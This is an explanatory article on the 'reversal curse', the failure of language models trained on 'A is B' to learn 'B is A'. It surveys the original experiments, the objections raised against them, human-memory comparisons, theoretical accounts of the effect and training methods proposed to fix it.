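# The reversal curse: why language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"

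## The 2023 discovery and its three experiments

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in language models. A model that learns a fact in one order during training often cannot produce it when asked in the other order. In the standard example, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Cruise when asked in a fresh conversation who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and ran three experiments on it. All the scores below are for models from 2023 or earlier.

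A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4 and most other well-known models are auto-regressive, which means they predict each token using only the tokens before it. Developers train them by next-token prediction on an enormous amount of text. At every position, they adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, and researchers often use it to add new facts to a model with little compute.

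The reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights. When a fact is supplied in context, meaning in the prompt, the model only has to read it back. GPT-4 could reverse the sentence about Cruise's mother without trouble when the prompt included it.

In the training sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", Tereshkova comes first and is called the source, and the description comes second and is called the target. A forward question keeps the order of the training text ("Who was Tereshkova?"), while a reverse question reverses that order ("Who was the first woman in space?").

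The researchers came across the effect while studying what a model can infer from its training documents when the prompt does not repeat them. In that project, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) noticed that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict Smith's name when asked for the mayor of Icardsville.

Berglund and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a model trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". The first is the logical point that if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. They called this argument a simplification, because a model learns to predict what people write, not what follows logically. The second, better reason is statistical. People vary the order in which they put things, so a body of text that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" than one that does not. After training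 on "A is B", a model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of "B is A" at least a little. The reversal curse is the claim that auto-regressive models do not do this. After training on "name is description", P(correct name | description) is no higher than P(random name | description).

### Invented celebrities

To test this, the researchers needed facts that no model had been trained on. They had GPT-4 invent pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and sorted them into three subsets of 30. One subset always put the name first, another always put the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. From the third subset, a model might learn that facts in this collection tend to appear in both orders. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, all of which kept the name and description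 in that order, for a total of 3,600 one-sentence documents.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on all the data and tested them on the two one-order subsets, using ten wordings per fact and direction that had not appeared in training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters (weights), and for a later run of the smallest model on a much larger dataset.

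| Model and dataset | Order in training | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B, 30 facts per subset | name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3-175B, 30 facts per subset | description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3-350M, 100 facts per subset | name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3-350M, 100 facts per subset | description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The forward scores for the name-first facts are lower partly because the marking required exact wording, and a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The marking does not explain the reverse scores. For comparison, picking at random among the thirty correct names would have scored about 3%.

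A model could have learned a link from description to name that was too weak to show up in its exact answers, so the researchers also compared probabilities. For each name-first fact, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description, averaged the log-probability of the correct name, and did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. They repeated this for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. Neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference in any of the twelve runs. With only thirty facts, the tests could have missed a very weak effect, but in eleven of the runs the correct name was slightly *less* likely on average than the random one. This is probably the most telling result in the paper. It also suggests that model size was not the problem, at least within that range.

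The researchers tried several ways to fix the failure. They swept 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, as in the lower half of the table. They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short artificial prefix to the prompt, but Llama-7b then predicted the right name no better after its own description than after someone else's. The most surprising failure was that paraphrases did not help when the order was held fixed. In the *Taken out of context* experiments, which asked models to behave as a training document had described, Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrasing raised GPT-3-175B's score from roughly the 2% of an untrained baseline to 17%.

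As a control, Berglund and colleagues tested whether the models could reverse a statement given in the prompt, along with three worked examples. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 96.7% in one direction, and every other combination of model and direction scored 100%. This rules out the simplest explanation for the reversal curse, that the models could not reverse a sentence at all.

### Real celebrities and their parents

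Experiment 2 involved no training. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their mothers and fathers. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent in each pair, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

The two percentages cover different sets of pairs. GPT-4 was asked the reverse question only for the 1,573 pairs it had already got right forwards, so on those pairs the comparison is 100% against 33%. This selection favors the forward direction, because nobody looked for pairs where GPT-4 could name the child when given the parent but not the parent when given the child, and some presumably exist.

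The 33% is generous, however. Because a parent may have several children, the researchers asked each reverse question ten times and counted a success if any of the ten answers was right. The caption to the paper's chart of this experiment gives GPT-4 28% instead, with no explanation of the difference. The GPT-3.5 scores in the same chart are averages over ten answers, and the 28% may well be the same kind of average.

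### Reversed instructions

Experiment 3 used instructions instead of facts. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One dataset gave instructions with the question first (answer this question with that answer), and the other put the answer first (answer with this when you see that question). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, which showed the models how to follow the instructions. The researchers then tested whether the models would give the prescribed answers to the remaining 100 questions.

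Llama-1 models of three sizes all scored above 80% with question-first instructions but below 7% with answer-first instructions. Even the low scores overstate what the models had learned, because a model could sometimes be right by guessing an answer on the same topic. The thousand demonstrations in the answer-first dataset were themselves reversals, which was much stronger evidence of the pattern than the thirty two-way facts in Experiment 1, but the models still did not apply it to new pairs. Berglund and colleagues only sketched an explanation, in which a training step that improves the prediction of B from A need not improve the prediction of A from B.

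### Objections

Much of the early criticism concerned the celebrities, and much of it was fair. Outsiders do not know what text GPT-4 trained on, so Experiment 2 cannot show that a given fact appeared there in only one order. The authors therefore called their conclusions from it tentative. They guessed that web pages seldom start with an obscure parent and go on to the famous child. After they posted the paper's introduction on the forum LessWrong as *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one commenter offered a competing explanation, pointing out that the reverse question would be harder even for an ordinary database search. "Tom Cruise" picks out one famous man, whereas "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could be any number of people. Experiment 1 does not have this problem, because its names and descriptions were all equally unknown.

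Privacy training may also have lowered GPT-4's score, but it does not explain the asymmetry. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid disclosing information about individuals, and when a journalist tried the question for The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, it replied that it respected the privacy of people who are not public figures. Berglund and colleagues had anticipated this problem and ran the same questions on Llama-1 base models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

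The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a note to their forum post, Berglund, Tong and colleagues conceded that GPT-4 could sometimes get from Pfeiffer to Cruise if asked differently. They expected more reliable failures with less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. They later agreed on LessWrong that Cruise had been a poor choice, since his mother goes by more than one name. A commenter there found that GPT-4 usually answered correctly when told that, if it did not know whose mother Pfeiffer was, it should list famous people and their mothers and see whether the answer turned up. This prompt still relies on forward retrieval, because the model writes "Tom Cruise" first and then recalls his mother. It is an early case of what later work calls thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer. It does not change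 the fact that the model stores the relationship in only one direction.

Another objection was that "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". "Socrates is a man", for example, does not mean that a man is Socrates. Commenters under *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued that a model is right not to reverse such sentences. Others answered that a sentence with the definite article, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer of Abyssal Melodies", states an identity, and the invented facts were of this kind. A critic on LessWrong argued that people reverse sentences by knowing what composers and chancellors are, not by applying a general rule about "is", so a failure would show a lack of detailed knowledge rather than of basic logic. The critic still agreed that a good model should manage these particular reversals.

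The linguists Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) make a more careful version of this argument in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. They hold that natural sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a quite different point when reversed. Since models learn from natural sentences, Weissweiler and colleagues find it unsurprising that models do not treat "is" as an equals sign, though they allow that it is perhaps reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible.

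This objection is stronger against the paper's logical framing than against its data. If a model merely could not tell which sense of "is" applied, the probability of the right name should still rise slightly, but the twelve runs show no rise. Berglund and colleagues gave more or less this reply on LessWrong, adding that even for a relation that is not an identity, such as "A mothered B", it would be useful for a model to learn some association from B to A. Experiment 3 also counts against the objection, since its instructions do not depend on the word "is". A later controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), used synthetic relations instead of web text to separate the two possibilities, and traced the failure to the order of the training text rather than to trouble understanding inverse relations.

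Some readers doubted that results from fine-tuning on a few thousand invented sentences would carry over to pretraining, where facts appear in richer contexts. One suggested adding follow-up sentences, so that the film title would be followed by "She also wrote and directed" and another title. The researchers replied that "she" refers to Barrington, so this would put the fact into the training data in both orders, and the reversal curse concerns only facts that appear in one order. The claim is therefore narrow, and nobody had noticed the effect sooner because ordinary text is full of such second mentions. As evidence about pretraining, the researchers could cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who had trained models from scratch on synthetic data at the same time and found the same complete failure.

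The bluntest objection was that the reversal curse doesn't matter. Critics argued that if people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, the question would appear in the training data and models would learn the answer, so models fail only on questions nobody cares about. The researchers largely accepted this for common knowledge, but argued that the curse still matters for important facts that are rarely written down, such as a recent scientific finding, because a model may see them in only one order. That seems right, though the 2023 experiments did not measure how often this happens.

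### Whether people learn in one direction too

Berglund and colleagues opened their paper by saying that a person who learns who Tereshkova was can also say who the first woman in space was. Several readers doubted this. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have long known that memorized sequences are harder to recall in reverse. The paper's appendix on human memory cites 1995 work by Li and Lewandowsky in which changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two use different mechanisms. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human result as stark as a drop in accuracy from 97% to nothing.

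On LessWrong, Owain Evans, the paper's corresponding author, went further and offered what he called a highly speculative guess that people do learn in one direction, but rehearsal keeps them from noticing. Someone learning Spanish mutters "casa, house, casa, house", which trains both orders. With other material, such as a poem, he suggested that people can recall chunks forwards and rearrange them in working memory. Commenters disagreed about what a direct test would show. One predicted that people would fail the Pfeiffer question just as GPT-4 had, because they store the fact under the celebrity. Another expected the opposite, reasoning that many people can recognize a name they could never produce, and that more of them might know who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born.

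Experiments published since then count against the simple form of Evans's guess. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) presented people and macaque monkeys with pairs of pictures and sounds in a fixed order over three days, then scanned their brains while presenting some mismatched pairs. A brain that has learned a pair produces a surprise response to a mismatch. The 31 human subjects showed this response equally in the trained order and in the reverse order, which they had never practised. The monkeys showed it only in the trained order. The picture-and-sound experiment included only two monkeys, so the human result is firmer.

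Many older studies of this kind trained the reverse order they meant to test, because they showed both items on the screen at once or accidentally paired them in both directions. This flaw bears directly on the comparison with language models. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task to avoid it. Participants saw one picture and had to choose its partner from two others. If B was the right choice after A, then A was the wrong choice after B, so a backward association could only hurt performance. Participants' errors showed that they formed backward associations anyway, even when a one-second gap separated the first picture from the choices.

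A second is long enough for some silent rehearsal, so Evans's mechanism may still partly explain the result. Choosing between pictures over 480 trials, with feedback after each, is also quite different from reading a sentence about a composer. But the participants learned the reverse link without being told to, even though it lowered their scores, whereas GPT-3 did not learn it after training on thirty paraphrases of every fact.

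## Explanations of why the reverse order is not learned

### What a single training step changes

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation in which training on "A is B" may slightly alter a model's internal representation of A so that it carries some information about B. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether the model can later predict A from B.

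A toy model makes the argument exact. Its vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d, and its only weights are a 4 × 4 table W, with one column for each input token. To predict what follows a, the model uses the four scores (logits) in column a, one for each possible next token. It converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Every entry in W starts at zero, so each possible next token initially has probability 0.25.

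Training the model on "a then b" uses the loss −log P(b | a). The gradient for each score in column a is that token's current probability, minus 1 for b, which gives −0.75 for b and 0.25 for each of the others. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these numbers, so b's score in column a becomes 0.75 and the other three become −0.25. The new probability of b after a is e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48.

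| Next token | Probability after a, before the step | Probability after a, after the step | Probability after b, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The other three columns played no part in the prediction, so their gradient is exactly zero. Given b, the model still assigns a the same probability as c or d. A second step on the same sentence raises the forward probability to about 0.65, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 1, but column b never changes. GPT-3 behaved similarly in the 2023 experiments, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

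In the toy model, b as an input and b as an output share no weights. In a real model, every token has a trainable representation that passes through weights shared with all the other facts, so a training step on one sentence can change predictions about another. A model at the opposite extreme from the toy would give each token a single vector and score y after x by the dot product of their vectors. A dot product is the same in either order, so training on "a then b" would raise the score of a after b just as much. This model would have no reversal curse, but it would be a very poor model of language because most words cannot swap places.

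Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, lie somewhere between these extremes. The gradient argument therefore explains why a model doesn't automatically learn the reverse, but it doesn't show that a left-to-right model can never store a fact symmetrically. Berglund and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a model might learn to store A and B that way after enough practice. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) suggests that this can happen. It describes models that avoided the curse and whose internal code for "husband", mathematically transposed, worked as a code for "wife".

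The toy model explains fairly well why training on a sentence in one order doesn't teach a language model the other order. It also needs explaining why models don't learn to reverse facts in general from the many they see in both orders.

### Evidence from pretraining

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, came across the reversal curse a month before it was named. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they investigated which training texts are responsible for a given output. An influence function estimates how a model's weights would change if its developers added one more sequence to the training data, and hence how much more or less likely a chosen output would become. It uses gradients taken at the finished model, without retraining it. The toy model addresses a similar question, but Grosse, Bae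 and colleagues studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The effect first appeared in a query about George Washington. The training passages that most raised the probability of his name after "The first President of the United States was" nearly all mentioned the office before the man. A follow-up test used training sequences written about things that do not exist, such as Zorald Pfaff, the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and gleem, a substance composed of hydrogenium and oxium. Rewording a sentence only slightly reduced its influence on the probability of the name, as long as the name still came after the office. Putting the name first reduced that influence sharply. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence did not change the remaining influence, so the model was responding only to the string "Zorald Pfaff" rather than to the fact the sentence stated.

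The same thing happened with translation, where it is harder to attribute to something peculiar to names or the word "is". For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin version of an English text, most of the hundred most influential sequences had English before Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print in full, it fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a sequence with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, so the English contributed very little once it came second.

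They also proposed that the reversal curse arises from how a transformer divides work among its layers. The lower layers process the tokens that the model has already read, and the top layers produce the prediction. The lower layers handle Washington as an input in "George Washington was the first President", but the top layers have to produce his name as an output in "The first President was George Washington". Unless the layers share weights, the model stores what it learns about Washington in one role in a different place from what it needs in the other. This matches the separate columns in the toy model and gives a reason for the separation.

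Influence functions describe only small changes around the final weights. Grosse and colleagues note that a model might still learn to generalize across word orders through some larger reorganization during training. Ruling this out requires training a model from the start and testing whether it does.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave six attributes, one per sentence: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

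The reverse test had ten questions asking for a person's name. Some gave only a birth date, while the easiest gave all six attributes and asked for just the first name. The researchers trained the model on the answers for half of the people and tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had read but whose questions it had never seen. Accuracy on the held-out half was close to zero, even on the easiest question, where a random guess among the 400 possible first names would have been right about one time in 400. Models that had read five shuffled and reworded biographies per person correctly answered over 96.6% of forward questions, such as a person's birth city, on average.

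This is a good answer to the objection that fine-tuning caused the 2023 results, because these models had learned the facts in pretraining. To check whether the later training on questions was the problem, Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions into the pretraining text from the beginning, but that did not help. Putting the full name at the start of every sentence did not help either, nor did using larger models based on the Llama and Mistral designs and biographies of as many as five million people. Accuracy rose when they reordered the biographies so that some attributes came before the first appearance of the name, but then the question was no longer a reversal.

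The original fine-tuning data stated thirty facts in both orders, which was perhaps too few to teach models to reverse facts in general. In this experiment, models trained on reverse questions and answers about 50,000 people still could not answer such questions about anyone else.

Order mattered even within forward questions. When the training biographies always gave the employer before the employer's city, a model asked for both did nearly perfectly if it had to give the company first and far worse if it had to give the city first. A model could also give someone's full birth date correctly but fail to give the year alone, because the month and day always came first in the training text. Recall of a fact seems to depend on the text that preceded it in training, and reversal is the most extreme departure from that order.

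Allen-Zhu and Li also illustrated the problem with GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It did much better at finding the preceding verse in the Bible by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so the model has seen verse and number in the order that each step needs.

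They concluded that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and that left-to-right training is the cause. The first claim fairly describes their results, but the second is an inference. Every model they tested for reversal was trained from left to right on next-token prediction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of how transformers represent information.

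### From the toy model to a theorem

In 2024, Zhu, Huang and colleagues formalized the gradient argument in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. Their central idea, weight asymmetry, is that training on "A then B" raises the effective weight from A to B but need not raise the weight from B to A. The effective weight from A to B is the score that B receives when A is the input.

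Zhu and colleagues proved this for two simplified models. The simpler one, a bilinear model, takes one token x as input and scores each possible next token y as xᵀΘy, where x and y are fixed vectors and Θ is a learned matrix. If every token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this is the toy model above (with rows and columns swapped). Training on one pair then raises the entry Θᵢⱼ and leaves Θⱼᵢ alone. The theorem covers random vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, so an update for one pair slightly affects the scores of others. The training data contain every pair in both orders except one, which appears only forwards. With enough dimensions, the effect of other pairs' updates is too small to matter. The training loss can become arbitrarily low while the probability of the missing reversal stays at or below 2/m, twice the chance level for a vocabulary of m tokens.

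They also showed that starting from pretrained weights need not help. Even if the model can already reverse its old facts, it does not extend this ability to new pairs whose probabilities start out near chance. This result counts against the idea that models could learn reversal as a habit, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. When all the vectors are almost perpendicular, training on one pair hardly affects another.

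The other model is a one-layer transformer that learns three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. Suppose the vocabulary has M tokens, the training set has N sentences, the learning rate is η and training has run for t steps. For a sentence in the training set, once t is large enough,

P(B | A →) ≥ 1 − (M − 1)(Mηt/N)^(−c)

for some constant c > 0, so the probability approaches 1 as training continues. For a reversal that was not in the training set,

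P(A | B ←) ≤ 1/M,

which is no better than picking a token at random.

The proof assumes a large vocabulary, a learning rate within a certain range, weights that start at zero, and a final token that does not attend to itself. Its most important assumption concerns how the model computes its scores. A real transformer multiplies several matrices together, including the token embeddings, and training adjusts each of them. Zhu and colleagues merge these into a single matrix and let gradient descent adjust its entries directly, which gives each input token its own row. If B only ever appears as an answer, its row receives no updates, and the theorem follows almost immediately. The proof therefore excludes the parameter sharing between tokens that might let a real model learn the reverse.

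Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, relaxed part of this assumption by keeping two of the matrices separate. After forward-only training, their one-layer model still failed, giving every candidate for A exactly the same score. But they also proved that adding uninformative statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data gives the right answer the highest score, so even a model this simple can avoid the failure.

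The theorem removes sharing, so the experiments that Zhu and colleagues ran on full transformers are especially important. They trained a 24-layer model based on GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 800 tokens. The 340 training sentences covered 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one, and the 60 missing reversals served as the test. After 3,000 passes through the data, the model had learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the reversals. These results are averages over ten runs.

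The researchers then examined the scores from each token to its partner. The scores were large for every direction in the training data and stayed close to zero for the unseen directions. All the weights in this model were free to change, so weight asymmetry is not just a product of the simplified mathematics. Still, 140 two-way pairs in an artificial language is very little practice compared with pretraining, and the biographies are better evidence on that point.

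The same framework also predicts that a model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences will not go directly from A to C, because no training step has raised the weight between them. The model can reach C if it writes down B first, which is the simplest case of chain-of-thought reasoning. On this account, the reversal curse is one example of a broader limit, which is that next-token prediction strengthens the links in the training text but not the links they imply.

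### One entity, two representations

The gradient argument does not explain why the general rule fails to emerge. Wang and Sun (2026) address this question in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* The binding problem is an old puzzle in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a system joins separate pieces of information into a representation of one thing. For instance, someone who sees a red ball next to a blue cube has to keep track of which color goes with which shape. Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers have a similar difficulty with concepts, and that it has two parts.

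One part of the explanation is inconsistency: a model may represent Valentina Tereshkova in one way when it reads her name and in another when it has to produce her name as the answer. If so, the model has nothing linking the two representations to the same person, and it cannot learn the pattern "A is B, so B is A", however many examples it sees. Grosse and colleagues had suggested much the same explanation in terms of lower and upper layers. The other part is entanglement. The representations of different entities overlap, so what a model learns about one interferes with what it has learned about others.

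Their experiments supported both conjectures, and the most interesting support came from a model they built to avoid the problem. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an internal representation of the missing content instead of the content itself. This puts what the model reads and what it predicts into a common form, which should help if inconsistency is a cause. The model learned to reverse facts without reversed or otherwise specially augmented training data, and without seeing later tokens. Adding memory layers designed to keep the representations of different concepts apart improved its generalization further, as one would expect if entanglement were also a cause.

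The joint-embedding result goes further than showing that ordinary models fail, but it is weaker as an explanation of why GPT-3 failed. A joint-embedding model represents entities differently, and it is not trained to predict tokens. The result could therefore also support the view that next-token prediction causes the reversal curse.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

All of these accounts, including the binding account, agree that in an ordinary left-to-right model, the weights that lead from A to B are largely different from those that would lead from B to A, and that training on one order leaves the other roughly unchanged. Grosse and colleagues measured this near the end of training in large models, and Zhu and colleagues derived it for very small ones.

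The explanations differ on what would fix the problem. If the training objective is the cause, training the model to predict A as well as B would fix it, and the model would not need a shared representation of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives this view some support. It found that models trained to fill in hidden tokens learned to reverse facts only when the training made them predict A, and that even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact.

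Wang and Sun would not count that as a solution. They think methods that rely on specially augmented data or on letting the model see later tokens sidestep the problem, and that a model with properly bound concepts should not need them. The disagreement is partly about whether learning "B is A" means giving the right answer or inferring it from "A is B".

A middle position is that the training objective and the model's representations both matter. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to recover A from a B that comes later in the sentence, whereas the reverse question puts B first. The objective alone does not explain why learning the first task helps with the second. In the one-layer model they analyze, it helps because the link from B to A is stored in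 weights that do not depend on position, so the model can use it for both sentences. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. Training has to require the model to predict A from B, and the model has to store the answer somewhere it can use for the reverse question. Ordinary next-token training on "A is B" does not meet the first condition, which is why even the toy model, which has essentially no representations, reproduces the result.

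## Attempts to remove the failure by changing the training

A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" never has to predict A from B, so the obvious remedy is to change the training so that it must. Since 2024, researchers have tried reversing the text, adding sentences to it, hiding parts of it, and adding statements that contain no information.

### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts each token from the ones before it, with the usual loss. The researchers compared four ways of reversing a text, which turn the 2023 example sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time" into roughly the following.

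| Type of reversal | Reversed text |
|---|---|
| Word | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
| Token | As above, but a word made of several tokens also comes out backwards ("ton ring Bar") |
| Entity-preserving | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Random segments | Through Time / director of A Journey / is the / Daphne Barrington |

The slashes stand for a special marker, and the cuts fall in different places each time the model reads the text.

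Keeping names intact matters because the answer to a question must be in normal word order. In word-reversed text, "Daphne" comes only after "Barrington", so the model learns to write "Barrington Daphne". Golovneva and colleagues tested this with invented pairs of names. They trained models on every pair forwards and half of the pairs backwards, then tested the other half backwards. Standard training scored 0%. Word reversal scored 95.8% when names had two words, 16.9% with three and 2.0% with five, while entity-preserving reversal scored 100% at every length. Reversing the order of random segments also worked, provided the segments could be as long as a name.

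The same pattern appeared on biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. When given all six of a person's attributes, a model trained with word reversal recalled 99.3% of last names but no full names. A model trained with entity-preserving reversal recalled 99.0% of full names but only 0.3% of last names on their own. When given only a birth date, every version scored close to zero. A reversed biography puts the name after all six attributes, and Golovneva and colleagues think the model therefore links the name to the combination rather than to any single attribute.

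In fine-tuning on the invented celebrities, the accuracy of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on reverse questions about name-first facts rose from 0% to 89.7% with entity-preserving reversal and 99.0% with random-segment reversal. For description-first facts, where the reverse question asks for the description, accuracy reached 70.0% with random-segment reversal but only 6.0% with entity-preserving reversal, presumably because entity-preserving reversal leaves the words of a description backwards.

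In a more ambitious test, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on one trillion tokens in both directions. They compared these with two standard models, one trained once on the same trillion tokens (data-matched) and the other on two trillion tokens without repeats (compute-matched). In the celebrity scores below, a question counts as correct if any of ten answers was right.

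| Training | Asked for the parent | Asked for the celebrity | Average of nine standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, data-matched | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Standard, compute-matched | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Reverse, random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |
| Reverse, 5% entity-preserving and 95% word | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |

Reverse training therefore helps a developer who has limited text, but slightly reduces general ability when compute is the limit, because half of the compute goes to training on the same text in reverse. The celebrity result is less impressive than it looks because the compute-matched standard model did equally badly in both directions, so the test barely shows a reversal curse at this model size.

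Training on reversed text can also teach a model falsehoods. "Alice likes Bob" does not mean that Bob likes Alice, and a model may not distinguish reversed text from normal text. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chains of three entities, asking models which entity came before the middle one and which came after. With unmarked entity-preserving reversal, the model swapped the two in 44% of cases. Putting simple markers around the reversed text eliminated these errors, so the method is still usable with care.

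### Letting a model write the missing sentences

Writing the reversed statements in ordinary English is a more natural way to supply the other order. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a language model write them. They put the training data in its prompt, asked what followed from it, and added the answers to the fine-tuning set. From the Barrington sentence, for example, a model can infer "The director of A Journey Through Time is Daphne Barrington". One version of the prompt covered one sentence at a time and included example reversals, such as "Science is more complex than engineering" from "Engineering is simpler than science". The other contained the whole training set, so that the model could also combine facts from different documents.

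On the 2023 celebrity data, this method raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on reverse questions from near zero to nearly perfect. The test was multiple choice, with one right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would have scored 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than guessing because the model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the description. Putting the whole dataset in the prompt, without fine-tuning, also brought the score close to perfect.

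This worked where the paraphrases used by Berglund and colleagues in 2023 had failed because those had all kept the original order. *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) compared paraphrases that keep the order of information with paraphrases that change it, using 94 Wikipedia articles about recent events. On reverse questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.2% without paraphrases, 39.6% with ten paraphrases per article that kept the order, and 62.8% with ten that changed it. On forward questions, the two kinds of paraphrase gave similar scores, 68.5% and 72.1%, so changing the order helped mainly with reverse questions.

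Model-written augmentation reverses facts in context, where models never had the problem, and the fine-tuned model is then trained on each fact in both directions. This works for someone who wants a model to learn a set of documents, but it isn't evidence that a model can reverse a fact it was trained on in only one direction. It also requires running a model over every training document, sometimes with the whole dataset in the prompt, which takes little compute for a few thousand sentences but a lot for pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 models, and their test involved choosing a name from four options, which is easier than producing it.

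Lampinen and colleagues found one case in which models learned some reversals from ordinary fine-tuning alone. The models scored above chance on reversed facts in a dataset that described a hierarchy of categories using nonsense words. The researchers suggest that related facts made this possible. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which links eagles to birds, the direction missing from the first statement.

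### Predicting in more than one direction

Kitouni and colleagues put the blame on the choice of what to predict from what. The probability of a two-token text can be written in two equivalent ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂)

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict text only from left to right. A model can do this perfectly and still be very bad at predicting an earlier token from a later one, p(x₁ | x₂). The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D! different orders (over three million for ten tokens), and Kitouni and colleagues call the failure to carry knowledge from one order to another the factorization curse. On this account, the reversal curse is one instance of it. This also explains why training on token-reversed text helps so little, since it adds only one more order, and usually not the one needed to answer a question about a multi-word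 name.

Their remedy was masked training with a varying rate. The Barrington sentence might lose its first two words on one reading, so that the model has to fill in the name from the film, and lose "director" and "Time" on the next. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share of tokens, often 15%. If every word is one token, this hides both "Daphne" and "Barrington" with probability 0.15², or about once in 44 readings. The rest of the time, the model can often guess one half of the name from the other. If the rate r varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability becomes

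∫₀¹ r² dr = 1/3.

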